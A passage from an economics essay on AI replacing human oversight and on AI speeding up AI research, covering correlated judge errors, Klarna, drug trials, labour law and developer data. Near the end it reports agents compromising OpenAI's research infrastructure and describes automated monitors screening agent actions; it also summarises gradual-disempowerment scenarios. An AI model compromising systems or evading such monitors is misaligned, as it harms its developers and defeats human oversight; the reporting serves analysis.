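independent judges. For the three leading models, that is 1.4. An unlimited number of judges with the same correlation would still amount to fewer than two.

Using another developer's AI as the checker may not help either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, but Hossain and colleagues found almost no such difference among leading models, with a correlation of 0.42 across developers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. The problem may also grow as models improve, since *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

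Small, freely available models do make different mistakes from leading ones, with a correlation of only 0.07 between their errors. But the small models were wrong so often that a mixed panel of eleven judges was less accurate than the three leading models alone (91.5 percent against 93.3 percent).

These judges were choosing between answers, which depends more on taste than checking an invoice does. Some shared errors could also be mistakes in the answer key, where three accurate judges would all be marked wrong. AI checks can still be useful when their errors are correlated. If an AI check costs 5 cents and catches 40 percent of errors, it saves the repair company 40 cents per diagnosis at a 2 percent error rate. Firms will use such checks because they save money, but they will make a mistake if they treat agreement among three models as near-certain proof and drop human review in cases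 where an error is very expensive.

### What happened when Klarna replaced human service?

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, became the best-known example of a firm that replaced human service with AI and then changed its mind. In February 2024 it announced results for an assistant built with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, or two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna expected the assistant to raise profit by $40 million. Repeat enquiries had fallen by 25 percent, and customers resolved their enquiries in two minutes instead of 11.

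Fifteen months later, Klarna was recruiting people for customer service again. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" (Ivanova, 2025, *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*) and that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" (PYMNTS, *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*). He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

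The reversal was smaller than it sounded, because Klarna had never stopped using people, and the new recruits were part of a trial that Siemiatkowski hoped would replace the few thousand human agents the company still hired through contractors. By the third quarter of 2025, the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents, up from 700, and had saved $60 million, according to company figures in Customer Experience Dive. Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna's total staff fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000 in early 2026, and that Siemiatkowski expects fewer than 2,000 by 2030.

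The savings were modest. They came to $39 million in 2024, according to Klarna's filing for its stock market listing, an amount The Information considered pitifully small. That is roughly $49,000 for each of the about 800 agents whose work the assistant was doing. Klarna's revenue was $1.08 billion in the last quarter of 2025, according to CNA's *Sweden's Klarna swings to loss as fast growth hikes costs*.

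It is unclear why the assistant's satisfaction scores matched those of human agents if the quality of service had fallen. Quick answers to easy questions may have kept the average up while customers with difficult problems fared badly, which would fit Catalini and colleagues' worry about firms that pursue whatever they can measure. Klarna's published figures do not separate easy cases from hard ones. They also concern staff who answered customers, not staff who checked the AI's answers, so they are better evidence that some customers want a human than that AI needs human review.

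Evidence on other firms is thinner. IBTimes UK relays a claim from CNBC that around half of the companies that replaced employees with AI suffered a costly reversal, which could mean anything from rehiring a few specialists to abandoning the system. An IBM survey cited by Ivanova found that only one AI project in four delivered its promised return, but projects fail for many reasons besides a lack of human checking.

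Ingka Group, which runs most of the world's Ikea stores, did not have to rehire. Its chatbot handles about 47 percent of customer enquiries, and IBTimes UK reports that the company retrained many of the affected staff as interior design advisers. The design business brought in €1.3 billion in 2024, but it is unknown how much of that came from the retrained staff.

### Who bears the harm when firms drop oversight?

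The LessWrong respondent who expected fast growth from cutting human oversight also called the prospect worrying. One reason to worry is that, in the freezer example, the company keeps the savings while the restaurants lose the food. Competition can also spread the practice. If restaurants cannot tell which companies review their diagnoses, a company that skips review can charge up to $3 less, and more careful companies may have to skip it too.

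Catalini and colleagues model the same incentive. Each firm pays the full cost of its own verification but bears only part of the harm from its failures, so it verifies too little. As its share of the harm approaches zero, so does its spending on verification. Catalini doubts that rules limiting AI to assisting people would survive this pressure, according to MIT Sloan. He would rather build monitoring into the systems and bring people back when needed.

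Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a more extreme outcome in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021). In his scenario, companies automate their management one after another because automated companies work faster. They come to trade mostly with one another, until people can no longer understand or stop what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up resources that people need to live. No company or AI system has to intend this. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI supplied both, that dependence would weaken, even if each AI system did what its operator asked.

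Both arguments are about how incentives could develop, and neither includes an estimate of how fast. They also concern oversight as a way for people to decide what they want, so reducing errors would not address them.

The usual reply is that firms have a financial incentive to be reliable, because customers leave firms that treat them badly, insurers charge careless firms more, and courts make them compensate their victims. Klarna's change of course supports the point about customers, but it took more than a year, even though customers notice poor service at once and know which company to blame. A court award has to be large to change a firm's behaviour, and Air Canada had to pay only about 800 Canadian dollars. These pressures are even weaker when harm takes years to appear or when nobody can trace it to one firm.

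Stricter liability would correct much of this by making firms pay for more of the harm they cause. But it would do little to prevent the outcome Critch and Kulveit fear, because an AI-only firm could satisfy its customers, insurers and the courts while leaving people with less and less say over what the economy produces.

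## Which constraints outside the firm will last?

A company can quickly abolish its own review committees, but it can't make customers answer sooner or regulators accept less evidence.

Conditions outside individual firms may already be holding growth back. The share of inventors in the American workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, yet productivity growth was weak. Jones and three other economists concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Teresa Fort and colleagues disagree in newer research, which the think tank EIG describes in *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*. They followed American firms' research spending, patents and growth for more than four decades and found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that each idea still adds about as much to a firm's growth. But the growth common to all firms, whatever their ideas, fell.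 EIG suggests several causes, including lobbying by incumbents and a slower spread of ideas between firms, but Fort and colleagues did not test them.

We need to know how much a friction slows production as well as what would end it. One permanent legal duty might take up an hour of a director's year, while another might take ten minutes of a doctor's time for every patient. The doctor's duty is far more likely to become a bottleneck because it is the only one that grows with output.

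### Can AI speed up customers and suppliers?

In the LessWrong discussion, one participant thought waiting for customers' feedback was often the main delay in software. Suppose a firm sells payroll software that its customers run once a month. It can write a new version every day, but it has to wait for payday to see whether the version works. Testing five improvements one after another takes five months. A firm with enough customers could give each of five groups a different version and compare them after one payday. This shortens the delay, but it favours firms that already have many customers.

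Delays between businesses may shrink more. In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase explained that firms do some work themselves to avoid the cost of finding a supplier, agreeing on a price, writing a contract and checking that the supplier keeps to it. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity* (2025) that AI agents acting for buyers and sellers could make all of this much cheaper. An agent can compare thousands of offers and hold many negotiations at once. It can also bargain for months, because running it costs so little.

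Suppose a manufacturer takes six weeks to change suppliers. It spends two weeks comparing candidates, two agreeing on a contract, and two waiting for a sample and testing it. If AI agents cut the first four weeks to a day, the change would take 15 days instead of 42. Better agents could then save at most one more day, because the other 14 days go to shipping and testing.

Shahidi and colleagues expect agents in existing markets to help people first, then replace them in some tasks, and finally prompt a redesign of those markets. New markets built for agents would start with the redesign. Markets that substitute agents for people may therefore compete with markets reorganised around agents, as firms may.

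The chapter is mostly a forecast from economic theory. It also describes new frictions that agents could create, such as congestion. Suppose 200 people each apply for ten of 100 jobs, so the average employer receives 20 applications. If agents make applying almost effortless and everyone applies for every job, each employer receives 200, even though the number of jobs and applicants hasn't changed. Platforms could discourage this by charging for each application. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for collecting their pages.

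Sellers may also make prices harder to compare. Many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it mostly did not.

Platforms can shut agents out altogether. Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, set limits on "buy for me" agents in 2025, and Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity that November over an agent that shops on customers' behalf. A platform may prefer to supply its own agent, which works smoothly there but may steer customers towards whatever earns the platform most. Shahidi and colleagues compare such agents to the shoes a bowling alley lends its customers. (Andrey Fradkin, one of the five economists, works for Amazon.) A rival could win customers by admitting outside agents, but where one platform has most of the customers, opening it up would probably take a court ruling or a new law.

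### What would ten times as many drug candidates change?

AI may speed up drug design, but it does little to shorten the trials in patients. In 2026 Anthropic presented a model that it said could help researchers design drugs ten times faster. If the whole process sped up that much, the 10 to 15 years from idea to pharmacy would shrink to little more than a year, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (2026). But the median length of clinical development alone was 10 years in 2025, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies.

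Suppose a drug takes 14 years to develop, with four years of research before the first human trial and ten years of trials and review.

| What changes | Years from idea to sale |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 |
| Early research is ten times faster | 10.4 |
| Early research takes no time | 10 |
| Trials and review take half as long | 9 |
| Early research is ten times faster, and trials and review take half as long | 5.4 |

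Halving the time for trials and review would save more time than making all the earlier research instantaneous. But clinical development, which took 8.9 years in 2024, has since become slower. Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) reports that the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 months in 2024 to 16.3 months in 2025. The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) finds that the gaps between trials also grew by three months.

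A better-organised company could shorten those gaps, which are partly caused by its own late decisions. It has less control over enrolment, which depends on hospitals and patients. Regulators decide how much evidence a company must collect, and the disease determines how soon a benefit appears. The FDA usually aims to decide on a standard application within about ten months of accepting it. Reading applications faster would therefore save little time, and the better FDA that Cowen hopes for would also have to change the evidence it requires.

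Better drug candidates do not necessarily have shorter trials. Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* gives the example of osteoporosis, a bone disease. Tests in rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs so well that 84 percent of Phase III trials, the large final ones, succeed, compared with an average of 58 percent for all diseases. But researchers must wait until enough patients have broken bones to show whether the drug helps. An osteoporosis trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs between $500 million and $1 billion. Only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

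Long trials delay each drug, but they don't limit how many drugs can launch each year. The three-worker firm spent three days on each item and still finished one a day. Companies launched 79 new drugs worldwide in 2025. With ten times as many candidates in trials and the same success rate, they could eventually launch about 790 a year, though the increase would begin about a decade after the extra trials. They would also need ten times as many patients and far more hospital staff, and the slow enrolment suggests that both are already scarce.

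AI could also produce more successful drugs from the same number of candidates. About one in ten drugs that enter trials now succeeds, so approvals could in principle rise tenfold. But fewer early failures would mean more late-stage trials. According to FDA figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, about 70 percent of drugs get through Phase I and 33 percent of those get through Phase II, so about 23 of every 100 reach Phase III. If none failed, all 100 would reach Phase III, and companies would need to run more than four times as many of these trials, which are the largest.

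Early results are encouraging but limited. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. In Phase II they did about as well as the others, so they kept their early advantage. However, the sample is small, and the advantage looks modest next to the FDA's figure of 70 percent for drugs in general, though the two sources may define success differently. As of October 2026, AIAIAI.FYI lists no AI-discovered drug with full FDA approval.

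A company can avoid some delays by choosing where to run its trials. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and the company only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told Teslo that trial sites there can take about half as long as US sites to start giving patients a drug. Selling the drug to Americans still requires FDA approval.

Larger savings would require regulators to accept different evidence. The FDA increasingly accepts laboratory comparisons in place of another effectiveness trial for biosimilars, which are near-copies of existing biological drugs. Regulators can also accept an early measurement that predicts the outcome patients care about, such as bone density instead of fractures, but establishing bone density as such a measure took 12 years. A new kind of Alzheimer's drug has no earlier product to compare it with, so researchers still have to wait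 to see whether patients get better.

### When can a new firm get round a licence?

In October 2010, a few months after Uber launched in San Francisco as UberCab, city and state regulators ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. In 2013 California created a new legal category for ride-hailing companies.

The same approach failed in Denmark, where Uber closed in 2017 after a new law required taxis to have fare meters and seat sensors. DoNotPay, an American start-up that advertised a "robot lawyer", planned in 2023 to have AI advise a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece. Its founder dropped the plan, saying state bar officials had threatened to prosecute him. Later that year, California suspended the driverless-taxi permits of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.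 General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024.

Uber's drivers already had cars and ordinary driving licences, and passengers could judge the service after one ride, so Uber soon had a loyal following. DoNotPay had no comparable following and had to operate in court, where judges and lawyers could stop it immediately. Cruise had customers, but it lost its permits after a single serious injury.

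Even in California, Uber still needed a political decision, but it brought that decision about sooner by making the state choose between changing the rules and taking away a popular service. Online advice might spread in the same way, since people can try it before a regulator notices. It is much harder to start building a power station or running a hospital without permission.

### Which decisions must a person make?

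Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the law classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit and education. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, override their output and stop them. The article does not generally require a person to approve each decision, but two people must usually confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. A bank could therefore have one employee oversee thousands of credit decisions, if a regulator agreed that the oversight was effective.

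These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, National Law Review reports. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months to August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Firms gained this time because legislators changed their minds, and neither better models nor new business models directly caused the delay. The same amendment added two bans on AI that generates certain sexual images.

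On 30 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or dismiss staff. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer who relies "primarily" on AI must have a person corroborate the decision, using evidence such as personnel files or interviews. The law takes effect in July 2027 and carries a $500 penalty per violation, though prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. It does not define "primarily", and union contracts can waive the requirements.

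Most firms should need little staff time to comply. If an employer with 1,000 staff disciplines or dismisses 100 people a year and spends two hours checking each case, it spends 200 hours a year, or about a tenth of one full-time job. A broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025 would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. A company that works through contractors would therefore seem to fall outside the new law, and an AI-only firm has no employees to discipline or dismiss.

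Rules for professional work could limit the gains from AI much more. Another new Californian law bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, as PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports. Suppose AI cuts the doctor's part of a 20-minute appointment to five minutes. Each doctor can then see four times as many patients, but better AI will raise that number further only if the doctor spends even less time on each patient. This limit applies to new clinics as well as existing ones.

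The package also bars lawyers from handing AI core legal work such as drafting briefs, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). How much either rule slows work will depend on what courts accept as a person's own judgement. A lawyer who spends three hours revising an AI draft has clearly exercised judgement, but one who reads it for three minutes may not have.

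### Can an AI own or run a company?

No major legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, so AI cannot own shares or be liable for a debt. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, also requires every company director to be human, and Britain requires at least one human director.

These requirements are durable but easy to meet. One person can be a director of many companies while AI runs them day to day. But the director is still responsible and may want to examine some decisions before accepting that risk.

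In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern described how a company could operate with no human members. A founder would set up a limited liability company, a common American business form, with an operating agreement requiring it to follow a computer program's decisions, and then withdraw. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this, and no prominent case has tested it.

Liability may be a larger obstacle than ownership. If a company with $1,000 causes $1 million of damage, its victims will recover very little, and a company with no owners has no one who fears losing a reputation or a career. Legislators could require such companies to carry insurance, as they require drivers to. An AI-only firm would then have to pay for the harm it was likely to cause, without needing a person in its daily work. Shahidi and colleagues point to a 2024 EU directive that extends product liability to software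 and its updates. The directive makes producers liable for defects even if they were not careless, so a firm can't escape a claim by having no employee to blame.

### How fast can the physical economy grow?

An AI-only firm also needs chips and electricity, and a takeoff across the whole economy would need more factories and homes. In 2025 the International Energy Agency expected electricity use by data centres to grow from about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 945 in 2030. That is about 15 percent a year, close to Besiroglu's rate for explosive growth. But data centres would use only about 3 percent of the world's electricity in 2030, and expanding the entire power supply at that rate would be much harder.

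American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically asked to connect to the grid nearly five years earlier, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. In 2008 the wait was under two years. An economy growing by 20 percent a year would be about two and a half times as large after five years, so grid operators would have to plan for a much larger economy than the one in which a developer applied.

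A new firm can sometimes avoid the queue. In 2024 the AI company xAI set up a large computing cluster in a disused Memphis factory in 122 days, partly by running gas turbines on site. Residents and environmental groups objected to the pollution, and the county issued a permit for 15 turbines only in July 2025, after about a year of operation. This worked for one wealthy company with tolerant local officials, but if everyone copied it, turbines would become the bottleneck. By 2025 their makers were already quoting waits of several years.

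Chip factories also take years to build. TSMC, the leading maker of advanced chips, announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began large-scale production there in late 2024. In the meantime, AI could help firms use existing chips more efficiently. Capable robots might also shorten construction, but firms would first have to build the robots.

Some experiments take time however many machines a firm owns. A company that claims its battery lasts ten years can test a thousand at once, but it cannot observe ten years of ageing in a week. Engineers heat batteries to age them faster, then assume that heat does the same damage as time. Better models could improve the resulting estimate of battery life, but an error might not show up until the batteries were in customers' cars. A change of government could end a licensing rule but not the wait for direct evidence.

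### Will customers go on paying for people?

People sometimes choose an AI over a human. Shahidi and colleagues cite a field experiment by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78 percent chose the AI. Those interviewed by the AI received 12 percent more job offers, although human recruiters made the final decisions.

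Passengers in San Francisco have even paid extra for rides without a human driver. In the spring of 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that rides with Waymo, a driverless-taxi service, cost about 30 percent more on average than Uber's. Newer cars and curiosity may explain part of the difference, but many passengers did not insist on a human driver.

In other services, the person is part of what the customer is buying. Computers have played better chess than the world champion since the late 1990s, yet people still watch grandmasters play each other. Someone who wants a friend's advice or a nurse's company may likewise prefer a person to AI, however capable it becomes. A new business can offer a cheaper alternative but can't make these customers want it. This friction, which the customers don't see as a problem, would end only if their tastes changed.

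A preference for human work need not prevent a takeoff. If people insisted on human work for a tenth of what they now buy and everything else became free, output could rise to 2.7 times its old level at Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, even if nobody changed jobs. If all the displaced workers moved into the remaining human services, those services would have almost seven times as much labour, and output could rise to at most about 18 times its old level. A shortage of human service would ease as AI freed people from other work, unlike a shortage of chips or of patients for trials.

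## What does work inside the AI developers show?

AI developers can do most of their research without waiting for a licence, a patient or a customer's payday. They get the strongest models first, have few old procedures because they are young, and face enough competition to want to remove every delay. The critics on LessWrong were thinking of these companies, among others, when they asked why the gains from reorganising had not already appeared.

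The developers' speed also matters because Aschenbrenner's forecast, like many other forecasts of a fast takeoff, depends on AI speeding up AI research. Most of the data come from the developers themselves, who want to impress investors and have no obligation to publish unimpressive figures.

### How much of the work does AI do?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that reached production and that it can trace to Claude. The remainder includes code that other software generated automatically, so people typed less than a fifth. But in this measure a line in a routine test counts as much as a line that fixes a failing training run, and people still told Claude what to build.

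The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Some of the extra code also did work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes may well have been worthwhile, but they did not speed up the next model's development by four years.

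In September Anthropic published a broader measure, based on Slack messages and other internal records. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached AL4 for 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development by August, up from less than 1 percent in February. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, and none of the work reached AL5. The measure does not show how many hours people spend supervising.

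OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has more detail on supervision. The company announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff now use 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. But over the previous six months, more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

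How many tasks a researcher can supervise depends on how long interventions take, which OpenAI does not report. If a six-hour task needs 15 minutes of her attention, she can supervise 24 in the time it would take her to do one by hand, but only three if each needs two hours.

### How much faster is AI progress as a result?

Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026. The median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own first trial had already found developers who felt faster while working more slowly.

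METR later made its own estimate, interviewing Anthropic staff and examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models between August and October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that, on Anthropic's own benchmark index, the models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The article gives METR's overall range, which allows for more kinds of error, as 1.3 to 3.

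Growth in computing power did not explain the change, and METR attributed about 80 percent of it to AI use in research. If that means 80 percent of the extra speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which found no sustained doubling attributable to AI.

| What is measured | Multiple of the old level | Basis |
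|---|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer | 8 | Anthropic's records |
| Researchers' output | 4 | Median answer in a staff poll |
| Improvement of Anthropic's models | 1.9 | METR, on Anthropic's index |
| The part of that improvement due to AI | About 1.7 | Calculated from METR's 80 percent |

Inside the AI developers, the gain shrinks at each step towards the final result, as it did among developers on GitHub, but it shrinks much less. On GitHub, the amount of code rose 17-fold while releases rose 30 percent.

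METR's estimate could be too high. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI improves fastest, and progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

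A forum post, *My picture of the present in AI*, gives a much lower estimate: AI speeds up engineering by 1.6 times but overall AI progress by only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because engineering is only part of the labour and labour is only one of several inputs. These numbers fit Amdahl's formula if engineering makes up between a third and a half of the process. They are based on judgement rather than measurement, and METR had access to far better data.

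A near-doubling is well short of the five years' work in one year that the LessWrong critics wanted to see. But it is a large gain for a whole research process, and Anthropic achieved it while its researchers used the models mainly as assistants. People still take part in the research, but the way they work has changed. At OpenAI, for instance, several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

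### What holds the rest back?

Faster coding at Anthropic made human code review a bottleneck, as it had at the software company that doubled its pull requests. Anthropic responded by having Claude review every proposed change before it can be merged. The company tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. The result supports adding Claude to human review but doesn't justify removing the human reviewers.

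Computing power is harder to add than reviewers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its 2024 research computing for experiments and other preparatory work, rather than final training runs. If a company had enough chips to run 100 experiments a week and its agents designed 1,000, it would still run only 100, and would gain only from choosing better ones. The agents also need chips. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing used for internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, but did not disclose the starting share.

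Nobody knows how far cleverer researchers can make up for fewer experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe one attempt to estimate this from changes in the prices of labour and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. They suggest that developers randomly assign extra staff and chips to different teams, or at least ask managers what they would achieve with twice as much of either.

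Some improvements in algorithms may also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues present an extreme version of this idea, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but quality counts only up to the level of compute. With 100 units of compute, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company adds compute.

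People also still choose most of the problems. High-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce. Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing each model only the work up to that point. The judge, another copy of Claude that could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's next step to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. Opus 4.5, the best model five months earlier, scored 51 percent. But when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. The models are therefore useful for correcting researchers' bad decisions, but not yet ready to take over the decisions researchers make well.

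Agents do best when a person has already fixed the goal and the way to score it. In one project, Anthropic had agents study how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week, while the agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic argues that AI advances mostly through small improvements, with great ideas arriving years apart, so automating the routine work would speed up progress even if people still chose the direction. METR's estimate supports this argument for a speed-up of about two times, but supports it less for ten times, because choosing the direction would then take up much more of the remaining time.

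### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

If a company doubles its research speed once, it progresses faster but at a steady rate. The forecasts of explosive growth depend on each model helping to build a better one, so that research keeps getting faster. Cunningham and colleagues call this *self-sustaining acceleration* and define it as progress that speeds up even if the developer adds no more staff, chips or other outside inputs.

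They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. They estimate that doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. But improvements get harder to find as algorithms get better, so research effort must also double for the next doubling to arrive as quickly as the last. The loop therefore sustains itself only if 4.5 extra points of capability about double a company's research effort, which is an increase of roughly 15 percent per point.

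The measured effect is smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. If AI added nothing to researchers' productivity then and multiplies it by four now, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. At that rate, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by a little under half, and progress would slow unless Anthropic kept hiring people and buying chips.

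A feedback loop can make progress much faster even if it is too weak to sustain itself. On these figures, the loop has a little under 60 percent of the strength it would need to do so. A 10 percent improvement in algorithms from outside the loop would lead to a further improvement of about 5.6 percent, then 3.2 percent and so on, for a total of about 23 percent. If a developer kept adding staff and chips at its usual rate, its algorithms could eventually improve more than twice as fast as they would without AI's help. METR's near-doubling therefore doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

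The calculation is very rough. It relies on a staff poll that probably overstates the gain and assumes that AI was no help in early 2025, both of which push the 9 percent up. It also combines an estimate for Mythos Preview with the score of a different model. But 9 percent is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. In informal Slack polls in October, some Anthropic employees said that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, according to Diario Popular. Those were the highest answers, and people estimate such gains badly. The models had also presumably gained more points by then.

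The calculation also leaves out revenue and investment. Better models bring in more of both, which pay for more chips, which make better models. This loop already operates inside AI companies, and it could push the acceleration past the threshold even if research alone did not. But it is slower than the research loop and depends on firms and consumers finding uses for the models, so frictions in the rest of the economy would hold it back.

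An acceleration could also be temporary. If two processes each use half the computing power in a training run and AI can improve only one of them, the gain can be at most a doubling, by Amdahl's formula. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of acceleration a "growth spurt". While it lasted, it would look the same as an acceleration that was going to continue.

Faster AI research would not necessarily lead to faster economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the *narrow* capabilities that improve algorithms from the *broad* ones that firms need. Optimising a program is easy to score automatically, so AI might become superhuman at it while improving slowly at managing a project or calming a customer. Anthropic's standard speed test measures one narrow capability. In under a year, its best models went from making a small training program three times as fast to making it 52 times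 as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect narrow progress to accelerate first. It might later improve broad capabilities too, for instance if a narrow system discovered how to make models learn on the job. Patel blames the lack of that ability for the absence of drop-in AI workers.

### Why did developers slow themselves down?

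In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure in the incident that ended with the attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July it shut down the service it uses to train agents, then restored it with many more restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also extended its monitoring and began requiring stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training.

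After preliminary evidence emerged on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, OpenAI moved work on the model into more secure systems. OpenAI reports that over the following week, among the training jobs it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers used 17.2 percent more on other models, offsetting about 85 percent of the decline. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2 percent. The added security slowed work on the most capable model but left researchers free to use the chips for other work.

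The company had deliberately restored this friction after spending years trying to remove it, and most of it did not involve people checking AI's work. For example, Anthropic's monitoring in August, which Mint describes, needed little human attention. About 30,000 agents were at work on its main platform at once. An automated monitor screened every action, usually within seconds, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of them. Ten employees could handle those 50 even if each took a full day.

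Safety work also took a modest share of computing power for a company whose research has nearly doubled in speed. In a sample week in July, it took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12 percent of the computing power used for research done by AI itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that the company classified work as capability work if it served safety and capability equally, so the true shares may be higher.

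Monitoring of this kind catches actions that another machine flags as wrong. It cannot settle whether the company should be training the model at all, and in 2026 people took back control of that decision. OpenAI did so after a failure that damaged its own systems and became public within days. In the freezer example, this is like the company having to pay for the second visit and much of the spoiled food. The episode is good evidence that developers restore oversight when a failure is visible and harms them. It gives much less reason to expect the same after harm that is slow, hidden or falls on others.

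A voluntary pause is not a lasting friction either, because a rival can carry on, as several industry leaders have themselves pointed out. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. In an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for government regulation and a broader slowdown. According to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, President Trump rejected new rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia argued that the companies would set a safe pace on their own. During the same weeks, METR was gathering the data that showed Anthropic working at about twice its previous speed.

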